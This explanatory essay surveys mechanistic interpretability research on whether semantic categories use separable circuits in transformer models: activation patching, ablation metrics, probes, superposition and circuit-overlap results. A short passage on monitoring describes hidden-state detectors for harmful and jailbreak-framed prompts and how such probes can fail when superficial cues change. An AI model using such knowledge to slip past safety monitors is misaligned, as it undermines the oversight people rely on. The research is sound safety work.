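# Whether distinct semantic categories use separable circuits in transformer language models

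## What a circuit is and what would make two circuits separate

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which stack many similar layers. A transformer has one set of learned numbers, called weights, for everything it writes, though some designs use only a portion of them on each word.

Suppose someone asks a language model for a safety warning and a sales pitch about the same electric heater. The warning says to keep the heater a metre from the curtains because it can start a fire. The model may produce the two texts through different parts of the network, or through the same parts carrying different information. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the model. If sales talk uses its own parts, a developer could tone it down without affecting the warnings, but if the two share parts, changing one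 may damage the other without anyone noticing.

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, a circuit is a small set of a model's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Whether warnings and sales pitches have separate circuits is difficult to answer because "separate" has at least four meanings, and two circuits can be separate in one sense but not in another.

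### The parts of a transformer

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the token's hidden state. (The technical literature also calls it the residual stream.) Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a series of additions: each layer takes in the hidden state, computes something from it and adds the result back. In words, leaving out some rescaling steps:

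hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

An attention head moves information between tokens. When the model is about to write what the heater might set alight, a head could bring forward information from the earlier word "curtains". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one token at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), links these blocks to transforming information and retrieving facts. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a running sum, so a head in an early layer can directly affect any later layer. Nothing in this structure keeps information about one topic separate from information about another.

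Researchers can divide the model into coarser or finer units. A component is one attention head or one whole MLP block. Each MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the hidden state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines small open models that have between 234 and 1,188 components but between roughly 229,000 and 350,000 neurons.

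A third way to divide a model is by directions in its hidden states rather than by its physical parts. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A property such as harmfulness may correspond to a direction in that space, in which case how far a hidden state lies along the direction measures how strongly the property is present. Steering means adding the direction to the hidden state while the model runs, or removing it, which should make the output more or less harmful. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

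Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions without naming them in advance. An SAE is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of only a few entries. Each entry is called an SAE feature. An entry active on text about fire hazards and little else would be a candidate fire-hazard feature, but a researcher would still have to change its activation and check the effect on the output before concluding that the model relies on it.

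### Superposition

Single neurons rarely have one clear meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in small artificial networks. A model can use far more features than its hidden state has dimensions, so it represents them as directions that are not all perpendicular. On a flat sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three arrows fit if they point 120 degrees apart, but measuring the strength of one then also picks up minus half the strength of each of the others. Interference between any two features can be much smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, where a very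 large number of directions can be almost perpendicular to each other.

Interference also stays tolerable because features are sparse. A paragraph about heaters is unlikely to involve Portuguese verb endings or chess openings, so most possible collisions never happen. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that this favours rare features, and that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. If so, warnings might be easier to separate from other features, but this is a theoretical suggestion, not a measurement.

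Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* is cautious about how much carries over from toy networks, and rates the detailed geometry as much more uncertain than superposition itself.

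If the hypothesis is even roughly right, though, warnings and sales pitches could depend on entirely different features in the same MLP block. A researcher who works with whole blocks would then report a shared part, while one who works with directions would report two distinct parts. Li and Subramani point out more generally that two tasks that rely on different features in the same component will inevitably share that component. Whether two circuits count as separate therefore depends on the unit the researcher chooses.

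### How researchers find a circuit

The basic tool is activation patching, which copies the activity of one part of a model from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know which parts of a model are responsible for completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The researcher records how strongly it favours "Rome" over "Paris".
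2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Louvre is in", and now favours "Paris". The researcher saves the activity of every part.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one part, say one MLP block, with its saved output from the Louvre run. Everything downstream of that block proceeds normally.
4. The researcher measures how far the answer has moved towards "Paris", and repeats the patched run for every other part.

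In a hypothetical example, the preference for "Rome" is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If patching one block lowers the preference from +4 to +1, that block accounts for 3 of the 8 points between the two runs.

Activation patching finds only parts that deal with the difference between the two prompts. A part that recognises English, or that registers that the answer must be a place, does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. To find what distinguishes warnings from sales pitches, a researcher therefore needs matched pairs of texts, alike in length, form and wording except for the property under study. If the warning is about a heater and the sales pitch about a sofa, patching will turn up parts that handle heaters and sofas. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt,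 and different measures of the answer, can also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Patching needs a separate run for every part, which gets expensive when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Edge attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate. An edge is a connection between two parts, and its score is:

score ≈ (activity along the edge in the clean run − activity in the corrupted run) × gradient

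The gradient is the rate at which the answer changes when the activity changes very slightly. If the activity differs by 2 between the runs and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Two forward passes through the network and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) finds a circuit by sorting the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeping the top *k*.

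The estimate assumes that the answer responds in proportion to the size of a change, which isn't always true. When small changes have almost no effect but a large one would, the gradient is close to zero and an important edge gets a low score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as the known failure that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients addresses. This variant averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one.

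The researcher chooses the cut-off *k*, because the ranked scores have no natural gap between parts that belong to the circuit and parts that don't. A looser cut-off gives larger circuits, which overlap more, and if every part is kept, all circuits are identical.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers usually test a candidate circuit by ablation, which means disabling its parts and seeing what the model can no longer do. They disable a part by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network and may put the network in a state that no real text produces.

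A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher disables everything else. Both come in degrees. Removing any ten heads from a model does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set of parts of the same size and the same mix of types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

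Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly when intact, 80 per cent without ten random heads, and 40 per cent without the circuit's ten heads. The circuit's necessity is then (80 − 40) ÷ 90, or about 0.44.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two hypothetical circuits. If the output needs both head X and head Y, disabling either one breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run achieves nothing. If either head is enough, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but disabling one has no visible effect because the other still works. Something similar to the second case happens in real models, where some attention heads become active only when another head is disabled and then partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda report a measurement in which this backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An ablation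 that does little harm is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

Real circuits seldom pass every test. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. The rest comes from outside the circuit, so a comparison of two circuits leaves it out.

### Four things that "separate" can mean

Someone who claims that a model keeps warnings and sales pitches separate might mean any of the following, from weak to strong:

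1. The categories are decodable: a simple classifier can tell from the hidden state which of the two the model is dealing with.
2. The circuits for the two categories consist of different parts.
3. Disabling the circuit for one category harms that category and not the other.
4. A developer can remove or change one category at little cost to everything else.

Decodability is the easiest to establish, and it implies very little about whether the model uses separate parts. A classifier would easily distinguish the hidden states for the English and Italian versions of the Colosseum prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that the model may retrieve the fact with the same machinery in both languages. Barez and colleagues stress that a classifier can also succeed on information that no later layer uses, or on something that merely correlates with the category. For example, warnings contain "do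 not" more often than sales copy does, so a classifier that detects "do not" will look much like one that detects warnings.

Even if the two circuits consist of different parts, disabling one may still impair the other, partly because of the cut-off for including a component in a circuit. For example, a head might rank in the top 9 per cent for warnings and the top 11 per cent for sales pitches. With a cut-off at 10 per cent, it would count as exclusive to warnings, though it matters almost equally to both. When Li and Subramani disabled only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's, performance on other tasks mostly fell about as much as performance on the task in question.

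Different parts may also do the same job. Researchers check for this with a transfer test, in which they take a circuit found on one kind of input and see whether it works on another. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that transfer tests and counts of shared parts can lead to different conclusions.

Inferring selective control from selective harm fails for other reasons. Researchers can see an ablation's harm only on the tasks they test, so a circuit whose ablation spares sales pitches may still be needed for recipes or first-aid advice. An ablation may also weaken a category without removing it. The model might write half as many warnings, and backup heads may restore some of the lost ones. Developers often want to change a category, for instance by making warnings more specific, and they can know which heads to disable without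 knowing how to do that. Barez and colleagues say that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control of the behaviour.

Being able to control one category separately doesn't imply that it uses different parts of the network. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that a network can keep independent computations in separate subspaces (sets of directions) even if no neuron serves only one of them. Two categories could then use exactly the same heads and blocks, and a developer could still alter one of them by changing the hidden state along that category's own directions. High overlap is a reason to doubt that two categories use separate components, but it doesn't settle whether they use separate directions.

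For a developer, the most useful definition is that two categories are separable when disabling or changing the parts behind either one leaves the other largely intact.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose task A is writing warnings and task B is writing sales pitches. The circuit for A consists of attention heads 1 to 10, and the circuit for B consists of heads 6 to 15.

The standard measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number of parts in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no parts in common. Here the two circuits share heads 6 to 10 and have 15 distinct heads between them, so the index is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

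If two circuits of ten heads share five, their overlap is 0.33 (five shared heads out of 15 distinct ones). How much this overlap matters depends on how many heads the model has. Two random sets of ten would almost never share five heads in a model with 1,000, but they would share five on average in a model with 20, so an overlap of 0.33 there would be no more than expected by chance.

Next, a researcher ablates each circuit in turn and measures how many percentage points of accuracy each task loses.

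| Ablated circuit | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A (heads 1–10) | 50 | 25 |
| Circuit B (heads 6–15) | 30 | 55 |

Li and Subramani summarise such a table with the specificity gap, which is the drop in performance on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop on the same task when other tasks' circuits are ablated. With two tasks there is only one other circuit, so the gap is 50 − 30 = 20 points for task A and 55 − 25 = 30 points for task B. A gap near zero would mean that ablating other tasks' circuits reduces performance on a task about as much as ablating its own.

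Both gaps are clearly positive, which suggests some separation. But the gap doesn't show how much a task loses when the other task's circuit is ablated. Task A would also have a gap of 20 if it lost 20 points when its own circuit was ablated and none when the other was, which would be a very different situation for a developer.

Barez and colleagues define specificity differently. They hold the circuit fixed and compare tasks, dividing the effect on the target task by the summed effects on all the tasks tested. Circuit A scores 50 ÷ (50 + 25) = 0.67 and circuit B scores 55 ÷ (55 + 30) = 0.65. Because task B has the larger gap but circuit A has the slightly higher score, a claim that one circuit is "more specific" needs to include the formula.

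An obvious next experiment is to ablate heads 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15 one group at a time. If ablating one category's circuit harms the other category only because they share heads 6 to 10, then ablating heads 1 to 5 should harm warnings but not sales pitches. We can't infer the result from the table, because the effects of ablating two groups separately may not add up to the effect of ablating them together.

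### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists also use damage to infer which functions depend on which parts of the brain. Their standard is double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a different region does the opposite. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example that some patients with brain lesions can speak but not sing, while others, with lesions elsewhere, can sing but not speak.

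Two opposite losses are required because a single selective loss, though informative, might only mean that one function is more fragile. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reports that some people with aphasia lose language after a lesion but keep their other abilities. On its own, that pattern might only mean that language is more fragile. Similarly, if a model needs more precision to write a good warning than a sales pitch, almost any damage will hurt warnings first, whichever heads the researcher disables. Fragility can't also explain the opposite pattern, where other damage hurts sales pitches and spares warnings.

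The invented example doesn't meet this standard. The losses cross over, since ablating circuit A hurts warnings more and ablating circuit B hurts sales pitches more, but neither ablation leaves the other task largely intact. A clean double dissociation would look more like losses of 50 and 2 in the top row of the table and 3 and 55 in the bottom row.

Deciding how small a loss counts as "spared" takes judgment, and the random control can inform it. If ablating ten random heads lowers task B's score by 20 points, then most of its 25-point loss in the top row comes from removing ten heads, whichever they are, and the two circuits are closer to separable than they appear in the table. If ablating ten random heads lowers the score by only 1 point, nearly all of the 25-point loss comes from removing circuit A in particular.

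## Text topics that can be told apart in the hidden state

There is more evidence for decodability than for the other three senses of "separate". Researchers test it with probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states. Probes can distinguish between scientific fields, between genres, and between harmful and harmless requests, often almost without error. But some work mainly by detecting particular words.

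### Six scientific fields in eleven models

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, fed abstracts of scientific preprints to eleven open models. The abstracts came from computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. For each abstract, they recorded the hidden state of the last token after every layer. They then took the fields two at a time, which makes 15 pairs, and looked for a flat boundary with one field on each side:

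score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a direction and b is a constant. A positive score might mean physics and a negative one biology. If some choice of w and b classifies every abstract correctly, the two fields are linearly separable.

A flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of texts if there are more dimensions than texts. Saglam and colleagues therefore left out economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each. Each remaining pair of fields has more than 31,000 abstracts, and no model has more than 5,120 dimensions. Random labels would almost never be separable at that ratio, so a perfect score reflects a difference between the fields. The paper describes no held-out test set for this experiment, so it's less clear how well the boundaries would work on new abstracts.

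| Model | Dimensions | Separable pairs (of 15) | Average accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 15 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4,096 | 15 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 2,304 | 13 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 8 | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 0 | 96.7% |

The number of separable pairs falls from 15 to 0, but average accuracy falls by only about three points. Even the smallest model, from 2019, distinguishes the fields well. Computer science and electrical engineering are usually the last pair to separate, as their overlap would suggest. Wider hidden states also offer more dimensions in which to place the boundary, so larger models might score better even if they represented the fields no more distinctly.

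Accuracy rises with depth and peaks at or near the final layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the ease of decoding the input word doesn't change steadily with depth, and warns against concluding that early layers process words and late layers process meaning. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so high accuracy in the last layers may reflect topic information that earlier layers added.

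Saglam and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each field takes up. They ranked the directions along which a field's hidden states vary, from most variation to least. Often, fewer than 10 per cent of the directions accounted for nearly all the variation. In Llama 3.1, 10 per cent would be about 400 of 4,096 directions. This doesn't imply that different fields use different directions, since physics and biology abstracts could vary along the same 400 and still be separable if the two groups had different centres.

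Saglam and colleagues tested whether a few technical terms identified the fields by masking the words that are rarest in general English and gradually raising the threshold. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a threshold of 10 per cent, while the other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50 or 60 per cent. They conclude that information about the field is spread across sentence structure and phrasing.

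However, they also print an abstract with 50 per cent of its words masked and note that a reader can no longer tell which technical field it belongs to. If the boundary still works on such texts, it may depend on something other than topic, such as length. The median mathematics abstract has 141 tokens and the median biology abstract has 245, and masking words removes little of that difference. The experiment makes it unlikely that rare terms fully explain the separation, but the texts aren't matched pairs.

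### Code and mathematics against English prose

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for groups of topics without choosing the topics in advance. They took about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ran 50,000 documents through the model, and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped features that tended to be active in the same blocks. The measure of co-occurrence that worked best was the phi coefficient:

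φ = (both active × neither active − only first × only second) ÷ √(first active × first inactive × second active × second inactive)

Each term is a number of blocks. For example, if two features are active together in 20 of 100 blocks, neither is active in 60, and each is active alone in 10, then φ = (20 × 60 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(30 × 70 × 30 × 70) = 0.52. Features that are active independently of each other have a φ of 0.

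With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

The grouping ignored the features' directions, so Li and colleagues could ask whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. Their null hypothesis was that they don't, and that the features in each group are scattered evenly through the space. They tested it in two ways:

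1. They grouped the features again, this time only by direction, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels.
2. They trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction and tested it on features it hadn't seen. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above what it achieved with random directions.

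These figures show that the grouping is clearly not a coincidence, but they don't measure how far apart the groups are. With thousands of features, even a modest tendency to group can be many standard deviations from chance. The groups are also sets of directions in a single hidden state, so code and prose could still depend on the same attention heads and MLP blocks.

SAE features aren't necessarily the best way to detect a category. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which SAE features did not consistently outperform simple linear classifiers.

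### Genres

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained probes on Mistral 7B to distinguish five genres of text (instruction, explanation, speech, narrative and code). The best probe reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of a genre's texts that a probe finds with the share of its labels that are right.

The best result on a collection of web texts in eight categories was only 0.71. The paper suggests that these categories may be more alike. One of them, persuasion, is the closest to sales copy in these experiments. Its score could be higher or lower than 0.71, which is an average over all eight.

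As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of Mistral 7B with random weights. The probes did better on the trained model, and the researchers concluded that the probes rely on real representations of genre rather than spurious correlations. I think this conclusion is too strong, because training could also make superficial cues easier for the probes to detect.

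### Probes that pick up on words

A network with random weights can preserve a lot of information about its input. In an exploratory report on the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace trained probes for seven kinds of harmful request at 39 points in the model's training. Each probe was the direction from the average hidden state of harmless prompts to that of harmful ones. They measured each probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

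The probe's AUROC was already around 0.9 near the start of training, before the model could have learned anything about harm. Maruyama and Pace suspected that the probe could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their words alone. Even an untrained network turns each token into its own list of numbers, so prompts that share words tend to have similar hidden states. If "steal" is common in the harmful training prompts and rare in the harmless ones, the probe will give a high score to a new prompt that contains "steal".

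To test this, they had a language model rewrite the test prompts. It received all 1,000 training prompts in a category along with the test prompts. It had to keep each request the same while avoiding the main nouns and verbs in either set, but it could use rare synonyms, clinical terms or obscure slang. They had the harmless test prompts rewritten in a similar way and left the probes unchanged.

Early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy, they stayed close to the maximum even in the untrained network, so some superficial cue must have remained. That cue may be length or punctuation, because the instructions for the harmful prompts asked for both to match the training set, while those for the harmless prompts didn't. However, this wouldn't explain why violence and privacy stood out.

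Maruyama and Pace got a cleaner result with prompts from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On these nearly matched pairs, the untrained network scored close to chance and the scores rose during training, which is better evidence that the model learns something about harm. When the harmless prompts were also phrased differently, scores were again high early in training, so differences in sentence form can also raise the scores.

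Wang and colleagues had built the prompts to test probes on fully trained models. Their probes were over 98 per cent accurate on familiar datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent. On the harmless versions of one set of prompts, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right only 21 per cent of the time and mistook the rest for harmful requests. Its accuracy rose to 96 per cent after a language model rephrased these harmless prompts. Word counts also work well for related categories. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.904 for detecting toxic text without using a language model's hidden states.

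Some probes detect more than the wording of a text. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a request requires, such as looking something up, calculating, or changing something in the outside world, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. One is a question about how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a request to check an inventory, but the number is in the request itself. In all four models, the probes beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found a similar overall advantage for probes that classify steps in a model's reasoning. The main exception was breaking a problem into parts, a step worded so formulaically that a text-only classifier did slightly better.

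Choo and colleagues also found that the models did much worse than the probes when asked to classify the requests themselves, and concluded that models hold information they don't reliably express. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given only four examples.

### Monitoring and editing

Detecting a category only requires that it be decodable from the hidden state. Saglam and colleagues built a detector by training a small neural network on the final hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. It sorts prompts into four classes based on whether they are harmful and whether they are direct or use the elaborate framing typical of attempts to get around a model's safety training.

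The monitor classified 94 per cent of 4,210 test prompts correctly. It made no mistakes on the 2,000 direct prompts. Among the prompts with elaborate framing, it labelled 163 of 2,000 harmful ones as harmless (8 per cent) and 55 of 210 harmless ones as harmful (26 per cent). The monitor has 13.9 million parameters, and it let through fewer harmful requests than the 8-billion-parameter safety classifier it was compared with.

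A monitor that relies on superficial cues can fail when those cues change. When Wang and colleagues tested a probe for Llama 3.1 70B on a new set of harmful prompts, its accuracy fell from 99.4 to 0.4 per cent, meaning it classified nearly all of them as harmless. Saglam and colleagues' monitor may be more robust, since they trained it on over 260,000 prompts, including harmless ones that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. It blocked nearly all direct harmful requests in tests that included a separate dataset. But that dataset contains no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure whether the monitor raises more false alarms on unfamiliar text.

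Editing a category is harder than decoding it, because two decodable categories may still depend on the same parts of the model, and later layers may not use the direction that a probe finds. In the Olmo experiments, probes from the start of training scored highly, but when Maruyama and Pace added the probes' directions to the finished model's hidden states, the model produced nonsense or its refusal rate didn't change reliably. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards had more predictable effects. Some of the early directions may have failed because hidden states change during training, so a direction found at one stage may not work at another.

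Saglam and colleagues had more success with an instruction to think step by step. When they added the average difference between hidden states with and without the instruction, the models often reasoned step by step without being told to. They judged this by reading the outputs for 100 questions and call the evidence preliminary. They didn't test whether the change affected the models' other abilities, which a developer would need to know before making a selective edit.

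## Six tasks compared by disabling each other's circuits

Probes don't show which parts of a model a task depends on, but ablation can test this. Li and Subramani ablated the circuits for six tasks in five open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Disabling another task's circuit damaged a task about as much as disabling its own when the circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but much less when they were made up of individual neurons.

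### The six tasks

| Task | What the model has to do | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | Different numbers |
| Boolean Logic | Decide whether an expression such as "true and (false or true)" is true | One word, so that the answer flips |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Name the recipient when one of two people gives something to the other | The two names swap roles |
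| CopyColors | Pick the colour of an object described in a passage, from four options | The options change order |
| ARC Easy | Answer a multiple-choice science exam question | The options change order |
| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder question of the same kind | The options change order |

Patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the differences in the last column limit what each circuit can contain. In the ARC tasks, the question and the right answer stay the same and only the answer's letter changes. Those circuits should therefore consist mainly of parts that match an answer to its letter, and they may leave out many of the parts that handle the science.

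For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani ranked all the model's components and kept the top 10 per cent as the circuit for that example. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They define "reuse" as the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 70 components and 56 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 80 per cent.

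They ranked the parts by two methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). Both multiply the same difference in activity by a signal, but RelP computes its signal by passing credit for the answer back through the layers without losing any. They then set each circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples, with a random set of parts as the control.

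### Components and neurons

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are stable from one example to the next but hardly specific to a task, while neuron circuits are task-specific but vary between examples. Few neurons recur across a task's examples, but the task's neuron circuit contains only those that do, and disabling them is enough to seriously harm performance. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit under EAP-IG has 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, less than 1 per cent.

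The overlaps fit this pattern. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. Neuron circuits overlap by at most 0.19, except those of the two ARC tasks, which overlap by 0.35 to 0.56 depending on the model and method.

A large specificity gap doesn't make two tasks separable. In Gemma 2 2B, disabling a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all of Addition's accuracy and reduced accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks by 55 to 72 per cent, leaving them close to guessing. But disabling another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 per cent on average. That average includes closely related pairs such as the two ARC tasks, so unrelated tasks may lose less, but a developer who disabled one of these circuits still couldn't expect the other tasks to stay largely intact.

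The contrast between components and neurons remained when Li and Subramani disabled parts by setting their activity to its average instead of zero. The component gaps were then 1.6 and 6.9 points, and the neuron gaps were 36.1 and 30.7. The neuron gaps did depend on the cut-off, and shrank to 18.1 and 14.8 points when each example's circuit included the top 30 per cent of neurons instead of the top 10.

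The lists of components are much less reliable. EAP-IG and RelP produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed a circuit more than changing the task did, which is an example of the wider problem that one task can have several circuits.

### How much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks

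A circuit limited to the top 10 per cent of components can still contain nearly every MLP block. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG, its circuit for Addition consists of about 24 components, all MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit for Addition contains all 28 MLP blocks. A model with almost no working MLP blocks is likely to fail at any task, so we would expect a gap near zero in these cases.

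The random control can't fully correct for this. It should have the same mix of heads and blocks as the circuit, but when a circuit includes 24 of the 26 blocks, only two remain for the control. The measured necessity of such circuits may therefore be too high.

RelP selects fewer MLP blocks, and its circuits show some specificity in the Gemma models, with gaps of about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gaps stay within about a point of zero. However, disabling RelP's component circuits did only slightly more harm than disabling random parts (a necessity of 0.11), so there was little task-related harm to compare.

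The evidence for sharing is stronger for whole MLP blocks than for attention heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found that all six EAP-IG circuits share 14 MLP blocks but only three attention heads, although each circuit includes roughly 30 to 45 heads.

One of these three heads sends 76 per cent of its attention to a marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that have little information to move. Another sends 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, with a large share going to the words that matter for the task, such as the digits in Addition (34 per cent) and the names in IOI (47 per cent). The third divides its attention between the start marker and the rest of the prompt, including the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. These roles look general-purpose, but the only evidence is where the heads attend on 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani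 didn't analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do.

### The exceptions

Addition comes closest to having components of its own. Disabling the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task, but disabling those exclusive to Addition cut accuracy by 95 per cent on Addition and only 25 per cent on the other tasks. For this test, Li and Subramani used a stricter definition of a circuit that includes only components appearing in every example.

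IOI is an exception in the opposite direction, since disabling its neuron circuit left its accuracy unchanged. Experiments with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B suggest why. Disabling the 256 features that recur across IOI examples had no effect on accuracy, but disabling each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that identify the correct name differ from example to example. A circuit built from recurring features can therefore miss the ones that determine the answer. The same could happen with warnings, if the recurring features encode a warning's tone and the features that encode the hazard vary between examples.

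The Boolean Logic results provide less evidence about specificity, because disabling that task's circuits did little harm at either level. Gemma 2 2B was right only 51 per cent of the time on the test questions, which have two possible answers, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

### Three explanations for the overlap

The first possible explanation is that MLP blocks do work that every task needs, such as retrieving facts or converting words into a form that later layers can use. The 14 shared blocks are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with a simpler explanation based on size. Each MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B has about 8,000 neurons, so it has more ways to affect an answer than a single head and will tend to rank highly for any task.

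Superposition could also produce the overlap, since two tasks can use different features in the same block. The low overlap between neuron circuits fits this explanation. If superposition were also the main reason that neurons don't recur across examples, SAE features should recur much more often than neurons, because researchers train SAEs to separate superposed features. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, and most of the difference came from Addition (41 against 4 per cent). The specificity gaps were almost identical, at 28.3 and 29.7 per cent of the intact model's accuracy. Feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits.

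This is only a partial test of superposition because the SAEs left up to 53 per cent of the variance in a layer's hidden states unexplained, and the ablations didn't change that remainder. However, using a dictionary four times as large didn't increase reuse.

Li and Subramani's third suggestion is that reusing the same mechanisms for many problems may help a model generalise. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested a version of this idea in 13 models. They compared sums written in digits with the same sums written out in English, Spanish and Italian, and took the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons as the circuit for each format.

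| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of 1 per cent would overlap by about 0.005, so even the lowest figure is well above chance. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their circuit for digits also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was weaker in Spanish (0.58) and not statistically significant in Italian.

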